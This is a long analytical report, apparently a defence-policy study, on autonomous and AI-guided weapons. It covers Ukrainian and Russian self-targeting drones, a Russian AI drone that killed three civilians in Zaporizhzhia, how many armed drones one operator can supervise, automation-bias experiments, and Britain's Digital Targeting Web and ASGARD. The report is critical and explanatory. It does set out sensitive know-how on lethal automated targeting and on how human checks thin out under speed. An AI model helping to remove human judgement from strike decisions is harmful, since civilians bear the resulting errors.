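In those 50 seconds, the lorry may stop beside a bus or the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle, and nobody can call the attack off. But a person looked at this lorry less than a minute before the explosion and judged it a lawful target.

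Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a square 5 km on each side for 30 minutes and attack any military lorry it finds. The drone flies 36 km in that time, so its camera has to sweep a strip about 700 metres wide to cover all 25 square kilometres once. The software has to distinguish military lorries from everything else in that strip, and it chooses which lorry to attack. The commander may have good reason to think that only Russian supply traffic uses these roads, but he has not seen any of the vehicles, and his judgement that the area is clear of civilians could be half an hour old when the drone attacks.

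Jamming directly supports the first design, because the pilot has done everything except fly the last stretch, and the software takes over when the jammer prevents the pilot from flying it. For the second design, jamming explains why nobody can watch the search, but not why the target had to be chosen during the search. An advocate also has to argue that nobody could have identified the lorry before launch, that no other link would have reached the drone, and that the lorry is worth the extra risk of hitting the wrong thing. None of these follows from the jamming, though each may be true in a given case.

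The drones Ukraine uses for long-range attacks on Russian oil refineries need a great deal of autonomy in navigation, but none in choosing a target, because refineries do not move. The Lyutyi drone crosses a belt of jamming some 60 km wide and may fly more than 1,000 km. Drones of this type navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. A Lyutyi operator told Bondar that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan for the target and the route before each mission.

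Watling observed that close to the front, where targets move, Ukrainian drone operators "can see far more targets than they can hit". This supports making strikes cheaper and more reliable, but gives little reason to automate the search for targets.

The technical step from the first design to the second is small, however. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap, detects targets by itself and locks on from 1 km away. Its software recognises tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. The makers told Bondar they were working towards a drone that flies, finds and attacks without help, and that the system could already take a mission to locate and destroy targets within a set zone. An army that buys the kit to defeat jamming may therefore be buying most of a self-targeting weapon, and the remaining difference will be a software setting and an order about when to use it.

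### Keeping the pilot connected

The most successful alternative to guidance software is the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a spool of bare glass fibre as it flies. Video and commands travel along the fibre instead of by radio, so there is no radio signal to jam. A Ukrainian drone commander told the Kyiv Independent that the picture is also much better and that the pilot can fly into sheds or among trees, where radio tends to fail. Fibre-optic drones therefore solve a problem that supposedly requires more autonomy while keeping a *human in the loop*, since the pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second.

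Russia adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024, before Ukraine did, and the Atlantic Council says they helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region by March 2025. Ukraine has been catching up. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry counted 374,000 fibre-optic drones received through its procurement agency in 2025 and had delivered another 92 per cent of that number by April 2026.

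Fibre-optic drones' share of all drones varies greatly between units. In January, a Ukrainian military analyst put it at no more than 15 per cent along the whole front (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that by September it was 70 per cent in the National Guard, up from about a fifth. This rise casts doubt on Axe's view that AI guidance has largely solved jamming. If it had, a large force would have less reason to use drones guided by cable.

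A spool of fibre weighs more than a kilogram, which reduces what the drone can carry. Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* compares two drones with ten-inch propellers. The Vyriy Opto 10, with 20 km of fibre, carries 1 kg and reaches 80 km an hour, while the Deadliner Q1, which has no cable, carries 2 kg and reaches 110 km an hour. The cable may not be the only difference between them, but Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows Russian drones, also told CEPA that the spool makes drones larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. Soldiers also complain of long preparation, fibre that fails to unwind properly and whole batches that arrive defective.

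Range is a firmer limit on fibre-optic drones. Most Ukrainian units fly them at ranges of 15 to 25 km. Some crews go further, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of 50 km, but every extra kilometre of fibre adds weight, which leaves less for the warhead or the battery. The cable does not protect the pilot either. Watling found that both sides hunt drone pilots, including those who use fibre, and have pushed them further from the front.

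Armed forces can get around jamming without more autonomy. A drone can hop between frequencies or relay its signal through a second drone. Laser-guided artillery shells are immune to jamming, and ordinary shells need no link. Ukrainian assault units rely more on artillery when their own jammers are running during an attack, because the jamming would also bring down their FPV drones.

The case for a weapon that selects its own target is strongest against moving targets beyond the reach of a cable-guided drone, such as a supply convoy 100 km behind the front. People can choose a fixed target before launch at any distance, and a pilot flying a drone by cable can choose a moving one on a screen within about 25 km. A radio relay or satellite link may work at longer range on a given day, but nobody planning a campaign would want to count on it.

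### Weapons that choose their own targets

Ukraine has filled that gap with drones like the Hornet, an American design with a range in the tens or hundreds of kilometres. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, cites analysts' assessment that there were 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Sources disagree about how autonomous the Hornet is, or at least describe it loosely. RSIS writes that such drones home in on targets "semi-autonomously", which could mean ordinary terminal guidance. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, made a stronger claim in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a reprint of a France 24 report. He said the Hornet can "independently select its target" once it enters Russian-held territory, even with no connection. If he is right, Ukraine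 already routinely uses a weapon that selects its own targets, on roads that civilians in occupied towns may also use.

This would be a recent change. In March 2025 Bondar concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" and that people in the Ukrainian forces still made the decisions to attack. That summer, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. In the assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked without infantry, but people controlled them remotely throughout.

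There had been at least one exception, which became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and had killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had no link and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." These drones worked like the one in the example that searches an area, but with an even looser description of the target. However, the account comes from a company that sells drones, and the death count must have come from a source other than the drones themselves. The manufacturer called it a one-off test.

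There is more physical evidence on the Russian side. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a drone called the V2U, which Ukrainian technicians have taken apart. They found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Ukrainians have also observed V2Us selecting targets and flying in groups, apparently staying together by using their cameras to recognise markings.

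On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Andrew Kramer of *The New York Times* reported the Ukrainian investigators' finding in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Bondar told him that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

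The investigators found no antennas in the wreckage of this drone or others that had struck the city, so no pilot could have been steering them by radio. The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The memory was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code that showed what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station, where the software picked the exact point to hit.

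The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was in control at the end. The computer's presence is also well established, because the newspaper's reporters photographed modules inside two recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The public has only the word of Ukrainian officials for what the code contains, and those officials have an obvious interest in the story. The drone hit a wall on 6 July, and its intended target is an inference from its training. Kramer writes that the target was "most likely propane tanks".

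Other accounts of the attack were simpler. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote of a weapon with "no human involvement". The first description is fair, but the second is overstated because operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports. The drone therefore had much less freedom than one searching 25 square kilometres.

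The Zaporizhzhia drone was not fully autonomous by Cartlidge's account, because it could not activate itself, but it probably was under the Lords committee's definition. The worst thing about the attack was that people decided to send the drone to a petrol station in a city, and better software would not have corrected that decision.

Some experts draw the opposite conclusion from such weapons. Kramer reports that they want future munitions to be *required* to carry AI, because a bomb that can recognise what is below it may abort the attack, while an unguided shell hits whatever is there. This is a reasonable argument for software that can veto an attack, but a much weaker one for software that picks the target, and it is unrelated to jamming.

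### What carries over to Britain

In public, British ministers draw lessons from Ukraine mostly about quantity, cost and speed. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the London Defence Conference that cheap, mass-produced uncrewed systems had changed the economics of war, and that one drone can do the work of several artillery rounds, according to the UK Defence Journal. He attributed the overwhelming majority of casualties in Ukraine to drones and, like the review, wanted a "high, low mix". None of this requires weapons to select targets. The British Army could reasonably claim to have learned from Ukraine if it bought hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic drones, each with its own pilot.

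Anthony King, a professor of war studies at Exeter, thinks the 2025 review misread the war. In *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025, reprinted by Caithness Business), he argues that the review "vastly overexaggerates" what AI and autonomy can do, that true autonomy is still rare in combat, and that drone swarms would still need programmers and operators behind the front. After a year of Hornet and V2U drones, his claim about rarity is somewhat out of date, but his point about operators has held up better.

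Watling sees no obvious reason for NATO's leading forces, which would include British ones, to copy what suits Ukraine's defence. Ukraine is holding a long front with tired units and wearing down an attacker, while those NATO forces are preparing to retake ground from Russia. Senior Ukrainian drone officers told him that they use FPV drones in "extremely inefficient ways" because they lack other weapons. An army with enough guided shells and rockets would rely less on drones, so losing the radio link would matter less.

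NATO's air power also suggests that Britain needs less autonomy in its weapons than Ukraine does, provided that NATO aircraft can reach their targets. Watling notes that attacks by fast jets are rare in Ukraine. NATO would expect to hit a target like the convoy 100 km behind the front from the air, with a crew or a headquarters choosing it. If Russian air defences kept NATO's aircraft away, British commanders would face the same problem as Ukraine and might well want more autonomous weapons too.

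Terrain could strengthen or weaken the case for more autonomy. The methods Watling describes assume patches of contested ground surrounded by open country, where drones can watch every approach. Estonia, where British troops are stationed, is about half forest. Trees and low hills block radio signals even when nobody is jamming them, which makes terminal guidance more useful there. They also hide vehicles from cameras, so a drone searching by itself would probably miss more targets and perhaps misidentify more. The UK gained access in August 2026 to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs and their battlefield footage, but training data from the steppe may not do much to reduce these errors.

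The enemy is the easiest part of the comparison between Ukraine's war and one the UK might fight, since the UK is arming mainly against Russia. British drones would face effective Russian jamming. But Russia's methods are changing, and they include more than drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, treat drones as one part of a system that also includes more accurate artillery and air-launched weapons. They expect the methods to outlast the particular munitions, and caution that some lessons may not fully apply to a war with NATO.

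The case for terminal guidance applies fairly well to Britain, but the case for weapons that search for their own targets applies only in part. One motive for the second kind, a shortage of soldiers, might still be stronger in Britain than in Ukraine. Bondar found that the Ukrainian military's central aim in pursuing autonomy is to take its soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has more of them. King put Ukraine's frontline combat forces at about 300,000, while the whole British Army has about 73,000 soldiers. Fibre-optic cable protects drones from jamming, but each drone in the air still needs its own pilot.

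## How many armed drones can one person supervise?

Robert Tollast estimates in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that the British Army has several hundred trained operators of small drones, probably less than half a per cent of its soldiers. The Defence Investment Plan aims to address this shortage with swarms, which for now mostly means one operator controlling many drones. Tollast notes that a 2007 study put the limit at five vehicles per operator, and that one person can now control 100. But controlling 100 drones may only mean sending them along planned routes, which takes far less attention than judging whether each of 100 potential targets is lawful.

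### The fan-out formula and where it fails

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the "fan-out". They estimate it like this:

drones per operator = (time a drone runs unattended ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a drone can fly for 9 minutes between interactions and each interaction takes 1 minute, one operator can supervise 10 drones (9 ÷ 1 + 1). The operator deals with each drone in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again. Some researchers leave out the "+ 1" because they time the whole cycle, from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, which here gives the same result (10 ÷ 1).

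The number of drones one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early tests in which people directing simulated robots in a search gained little from having more than about eight. *FleetScape* (2026) applies the formula to inspection drones, each of which needed its pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. The pilot needed about 38 seconds to take over a drone by hand, including 5 to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones.

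The formula uses averages, so it works only if the drones need attention at different times. Suppose ten drones reach a column of vehicles together, and each needs a 30-second check within the same 2 minutes. The checks take 5 minutes in total, so the operator can finish only four in time. If the other drones wait their turn, the last check starts after four and a half minutes, by which time a drone cruising at 20 metres a second has flown another 5.4 km. Yet if this happens once every ten minutes, the operator is busy only half the time on average, so the formula doesn't show the overload.

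*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, includes the same caveat. Ten robots doing laboratory tasks would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of one operator's time, but these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". The paper suggests staggering the work and pausing any robot that has to wait. An attack drone with a small battery can't wait for long, and staggering would defeat one purpose of a swarm. Tollast argues that dozens of drones attacking at once could use up the defences that protect a Russian vehicle. Commanders will therefore often want drones to arrive together, so the operator will receive many requests for decisions at the same time.

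The formula also leaves out the time it takes an operator to notice that a drone needs help. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an MIT experiment in which each person supervised four simulated armed drones. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. The paper concludes that there would be "a clear upper limit" on the number of vehicles one person could supervise, because that person has to keep up with events.

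### One commander and a hundred robots

Field evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In November 2021, one of its teams took a swarm of drones and ground robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset assigned groups of them tasks such as surveying a building, and software could choose which robots to use. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

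The evidence came from two commanders over 12 shifts. They wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) counted as overload.

The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, when the team had visitors and tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. For an armed swarm, those few minutes would matter more than the 3 per cent average.

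Both commanders had helped to build the system and had worked on it for four years, so ordinary soldiers might well find it harder to use. The researchers could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so they used a typical value from a model. The commander also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries and watched for accidents. Another OFFSET team, which describes its work in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the running of a swarm into five roles, including an operator under the commander and an engineer who monitored the network and the robots' health.

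The exercise differed most from combat in its targets. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and high-value targets, and a robot read each tag and looked up its meaning, so no commander had to decide whether a blurred figure on a screen was a soldier or a farmer. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct about 100 robots, but it did not test whether one person can judge targets for them.

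*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), a newer British study, tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. In the study, 34 online volunteers watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one that vanished. Small changes in the swarm's size between clips made little difference to accuracy, but when the swarm grew by eight, people did worse than when they had already been watching a swarm of the larger size. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones might have the same trouble. The task was artificial, and the researchers expect software to do most of this kind of monitoring. They also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because so much depends on the task and the controls.

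### What British trials have tested

The published ratios for British trials are much smaller, and some trials have no published ratio. In a reconnaissance trial by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research arm, one operator in a crewed vehicle controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles, according to Defence Leaders' *A Reconnaissance Coup*. ASDNews' *Successful Trial Paves the Way for Improved Reconnaissance* (2025) reports that recognition software on the uncrewed vehicles classified threats and passed them to the operator.

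In the more ambitious Army Warfighting Experiment of 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain with swarms that, in the words of the Australian Department of Defence (2026), were "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". An Australian drone operator said the drones flew to a location and software divided the sector between them. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) compares supervising a swarm to giving a soldier orders, because a swarm needs clear rules about what it may and may not do before it acts. Neither account reports how many drones there were per operator or how often an operator caught a mistake. The Army plans to mix real and virtual drones next year to reach the size of swarm it might use in combat, which would be a good opportunity to measure both.

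### Do operators trust the software too much?

Even an operator who has time to make every check may simply accept what the software recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, and recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how common it is.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often deferred to a robot when identifying targets. In the first experiment, 135 people watched pictures of places flash by, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried before deciding whether to fire a missile. A humanlike robot gave a second opinion, which was random, although participants did not know that. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their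 accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The researchers had deliberately made the task hard, and participants who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with.

Future officers did better than civilians in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. Across all the easier rounds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for civilians of similar age and education. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is a sensible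 reason to trust it.

Kahn and her colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. For cadets, it is a share of 516 trials, nearly every easy round in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet, so there was nothing to change. Rejecting good advice can be deadly, though. Kahn and her colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the ship's computer, which had identified it correctly.

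The largest experiment found distrust of AI rather than over-trust. It involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. He cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

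These results may be compatible. People seem to defer to a machine when they can't judge for themselves, and to resist it when they have training and the likely harm is obvious. An overloaded drone operator with a few seconds to look at a poor picture could easily be unable to judge. None of the three experiments tested a person approving dozens of attacks in quick succession, so they may understate the problem for swarms. Better software might not solve it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen the software identify 200 vehicles correctly has little reason to check the next one carefully.

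### Four ways to reduce the load

One remedy is for the operator to approve a group attack once, for example on all ten vehicles in a column. This works well if the vehicles are plainly a tank company in open country, because one judgement covers them all, but badly if they are ten scattered vehicles that software has put on a list. If the software identifies each vehicle correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole list is right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a civilian aircraft that a drone's AI wrongly lists as a threat and a hurried pilot overlooks. The operator can still refuse the whole attack, or approve it and then call off individual drones if the controls allow it and there is time.

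A commander who limits the area and time of an attack in advance does not have to attend to the drones during it. The interaction time in the fan-out formula then falls to almost nothing, so by that formula one person can supervise any number of drones. This is a good reason not to treat fan-out as a measure of control. As with the single drone searching for lorries, the commander does not know which vehicles the swarm will hit, and without a link cannot stop any of the attacks. Tight limits partly make up for this. A commander who has just watched a single square kilometre and allows a five-minute search knows much more about what the drones will find than one who allows 30 minutes over 25 square kilometres.

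An operator who can only veto attacks is "on the loop", while one who must approve them is "in the loop". Both may see the same information, and the operator with a veto can stop any single attack, but only by noticing the error in time. Suppose ten drones each give 30 seconds' warning at the same moment, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The operator can check only one, and the other nine fire, whereas they would have waited if each attack needed approval.

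Mitchell and colleagues tested a veto in their 2005 experiment. In the most automated of four versions, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator stopped them, with up to 30 seconds' warning each time. This version performed best on several measures, but its drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell saw evidence of automation bias among the operators with a veto. Only 12 people took part in the whole experiment, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment is still a more direct test than the later studies because participants supervised several armed drones at once.

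Adding operators preserves the most control. Three people could make all ten checks within 2 minutes, and they could look at each target individually and refuse it. A swarm of 100 drones arriving together would need 25 people. That is a large commitment for an army with several hundred operators, each of whom also depends on drivers, engineers and communications specialists. But the people making the checks would not fly the drones, so they might need less training than pilots, and flying 100 drones by hand would take 100 people.

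## What do people decide in the Digital Targeting Web?

The drones in the examples so far found targets with their own cameras. In the force the 2025 review describes, information about many targets will come from elsewhere, such as a satellite, a radar, an ally's aircraft, or software that combines all of these. The Ministry of Defence is building the Digital Targeting Web to get that information to people and weapons faster. The web will strongly influence what an officer sees before approving an attack and how long the officer has to look at it, although it does not carry out attacks itself.

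### One tank's path through the web

In May 2026 POST, the office that advises Parliament on science and technology, described the web as a series of connected systems rather than a single one. Much of it will come from equipment the forces already own. DSEI Gateway News' *UK outlines key requirements for Digital Targeting Web* (2025) quotes a senior officer who put the share at "something like 70% of what we need". The Defence Investment Plan added £1.8bn. Janes reported that British commandos had tested a first version in Norway, and the government has promised a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. But RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* notes that the initiative has no end state, so it is hard to say what a finished web would leave for people to do.

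POST gives the hypothetical example of a ground radar that detects what may be an enemy tank. The web alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, the drone confirms the tank's position, and software matches the tank to the best weapon within reach. Project ASGARD, the Army's part of the web, follows a similar sequence of five steps, which Rozouvan reported in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this division of work:

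| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Passes on the radar signal | May report a sighting themselves |
| Identify | Labels the object a tank and ranks it against other targets | Can send the drone for a closer look |
| Weapon | Suggests a gun, an armed drone or a friendly tank | Can choose a different weapon |
| Decide | Displays the target and the suggestion | Approve or refuse the strike |
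| Effect | Sends the coordinates to the weapon | Fire it, if it has a crew |

The entries for people are partly inferred, because POST's tank example ends before anyone approves a strike. In POST's other example, enemy drones approach a British base on an island, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down.

The decision to strike is the fourth of five steps, and software may carry out most of the first three. The commander receives an object that has already been labelled, ranked and matched to a weapon. He can refuse the strike, but he cannot easily notice what is missing from the screen. For example, the software may have filtered out a bus beside the tank as noise.

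Other people will have made important decisions before the radar detected anything. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes the British framework. A targeting directive defines what the forces may target and who may take which decisions. Rules of engagement set the circumstances in which they may use force, and a "no strike list" names places they must not attack. If an attack could harm civilians, someone with the authority to accept that risk has to do so. Ministers make the most sensitive decisions themselves.

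How carefully people examine a target also depends on when it appears. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target during planning, often days or weeks ahead, and give it the most preparation. Dynamic targeting leaves people the least time to check anything, because it deals with targets that emerge or are located during operations, like the tank, which may drive off within minutes. According to the RUSI commentary, the early work on the web has concentrated on deliberate targeting, but Tollast and colleagues report that the ministry also wants the web to multiply dynamic strikes.

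### ASGARD and its 26 suppliers

Before ASGARD, soldiers in a headquarters worked on different systems and turned their chairs towards each other to explain what they could see. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD* calls this "swivel chairing" and reports that the project aimed to automate as much as possible of the process from reconnaissance to strike. The Army awarded the first contracts in January 2025, four months before the exercise in Estonia. It used the system again in May 2026, in an exercise called Arrcade Strike.

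General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, "What took hours, now takes minutes." Another senior officer told reporters that the process used to take hours or even days and now takes "seconds or minutes", according to Rozouvan.

The effect on human involvement depends on which part of the process got shorter. Suppose soldiers used to spend two hours copying coordinates between systems and ten minutes judging whether the target was lawful. Software could eliminate the copying and leave the commander just as long to judge, or even longer, but it could also cut the judgment to one minute. The ministry does not seem to have published a breakdown of the time saved, or the number of mistakes soldiers made with and without the system. But if the whole process sometimes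 takes only seconds, nobody can have spent a minute studying the picture in those cases.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) named 26 companies that had won places on the framework through which it will buy most of ASGARD. They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, as well as BT, Deloitte and Oracle. Each company's contract has a nominal value of £1 and lets it compete with the others for later work. The ministry may spend up to £180m on that work over four years, but has not committed itself to spending anything. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* therefore went too far in reporting that the companies had contracts "to develop autonomous targeting systems". Some of the work will also be fairly ordinary. Its five categories are data integration, "accelerators" such as machine-learning models and automated workflows,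 applications, computing equipment for the front line, and expert services.

The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025) invited bids to transform "decision-support and decision-making software". The award notice five months later mentions only "decision-supporting capabilities". The first phrase looks significant because the official account of the web rules out software that *makes* decisions, but it may just be loose drafting, and the ministry soon replaced that version of the notice. The specifications for each piece of work would be better evidence, because they will have to set out what the software does without human approval.

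### "Automation by default, human by exception"

Officially, people make the decisions with support from the web. POST calls it a decision-support system for human operators. The Ministry of Defence gave companies a longer account in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* on 20 March 2026. In one of its scenarios, AI finds and ranks threats and makes recommendations, then human operators "validate AI outputs" to ensure that they comply with the rules of engagement.

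The same document requires people to stay "in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the software decides and people assist. The intended meaning is almost certainly the reverse. The slip is unfortunate in the ministry's main public request to industry, especially since the requirement that the system "must automatically identify targets using all-source data" is much clearer. One of the book's guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust".

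Officials used blunter language in private the same month. Tollast and colleagues quote slides from a March 2026 industry day at which the Defence Targeting Enterprise, the ministry's office for coordinating this work, listed "automation by default, human by exception" among its strategic principles. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reportedly quoted the phrase in November as "autonomous by default". The ministry does not seem to have published the slides, so both versions could be in them. The RUSI wording is safer to use because its footnote identifies the event, the office and the month.

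Automation can mean only that software forwards a radar track to the right headquarters without a clerk, whereas "autonomous" suggests that the software chooses what to do. But with either word, "human by exception", the second half of the RUSI version, raises the harder question.

Banks work by exception when software approves ordinary card payments and refers the odd ones to staff. Moving data through the web this way would not reduce anyone's control over an attack, but if strikes were approved this way, people would see only the targets that the software found doubtful, and its confident mistakes would go through. The quoted principle does not specify which steps it covers. The Challenge Book's scenario, in which operators validate what the AI produces, supports the reading that it covers only the movement of data. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often lack a shared understanding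 of how their own jobs will change, and they cite the principle as one reason for the uncertainty. A senior policymaker, however, told them that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades.

Another principle on the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They argue that safeguards add steps and therefore time, and that even automated ones can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. The criticism is somewhat more credible because two of the paper's four sponsors, Leonardo and Systematic, are among the 26 ASGARD suppliers and have little to gain from it.

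The RUSI argument is a little too strong on speed alone. A check always takes longer than no check, but an automatic check can be much faster than the manual one it replaces. Software could compare a target's coordinates with the no strike list instantly, while an officer might need several minutes. Good testing can also save time later if it gives commanders reason to rely on a system without repeating its work. This may be all the ministry meant. Its Challenge Book refers to "policy-as-code", the practice of writing rules into software that applies them automatically.

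The second half of the principle is harder to defend, because legal safeguards exist partly to constrain attacks. If a proportionality assessment shows that an attack would kill too many civilians, the attack has to stop, and the tempo drops. Automation can't change that unless the software never flags an attack as disproportionate. Proportionality is also harder to write into code than a list of protected places, because somebody has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage of each strike.

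The ministry does not seem to have answered the RUSI criticism in public. A month before the industry day, policy officials had told the researchers that they wanted to raise the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality", a more careful aim than the one on the slides. But some practitioners doubted that the UK needs such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, often because its enemies do not feel bound by them. The 2025 review had mentioned rivals' lower standards without arguing that Britain should lower its own, but some of the people who may operate the web apparently think it should.

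### From 20 minutes to 29 seconds

No official figure exists for how many targets the web should produce. An industry-day slide gave the goal as "XX targets in XX time", with the numbers left blank. Based on reports of "hundreds" of targets, 500 a week would mean a new one about every 20 minutes (10,080 minutes ÷ 500). But Tollast and colleagues expect hundreds per day in a large war, and 500 a day would mean one every 2 minutes and 53 seconds. They also mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one about every 29 seconds (86,400 seconds ÷ 3,000), though this is not a UK goal.

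These intervals are not the time available for each decision, since several people can work at once. Assume that a proper check takes 30 minutes, including a look at recent images, the no strike list and the likely harm to civilians. The work then needs at least this many people:

| Targets | One arrives every | People checking at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 500 a week | 20 minutes | 2 |
| 500 a day | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 11 |
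| 3,000 a day | 29 seconds | 63 |

With three shifts a day, the workload in the last row would require 189 people who do nothing else. Five people handling the same flow would have 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each target. The figures also assume that targets arrive at a steady rate, but real targets would arrive in clusters, as when drones reach a column of vehicles all at once.

An army could find 189 people if it considered the checks important enough, but these systems are attractive partly because they save staff. Tollast and colleagues write that platforms such as Maven, the American targeting software that NATO also uses, reduce the number of targeting staff by automating many tasks or making them redundant. If the ministry uses the web both to find more targets and to employ fewer people on targeting, both changes will reduce the time available for each check.

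The war in Ukraine has already reached these speeds. POST reports that Ukraine's digital ministry said its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, or one every 43 seconds across the whole front. British targeting could be just as demanding. The head of the Army wants a single brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a formation that Tollast and colleagues examine. Russia's 6th Combined Arms Army has 170 drone crews. The headquarters of such an army and of its divisions and supporting units would add 40 to 45 targets, and the army would also have dozens of air-defence systems and scores of guns.

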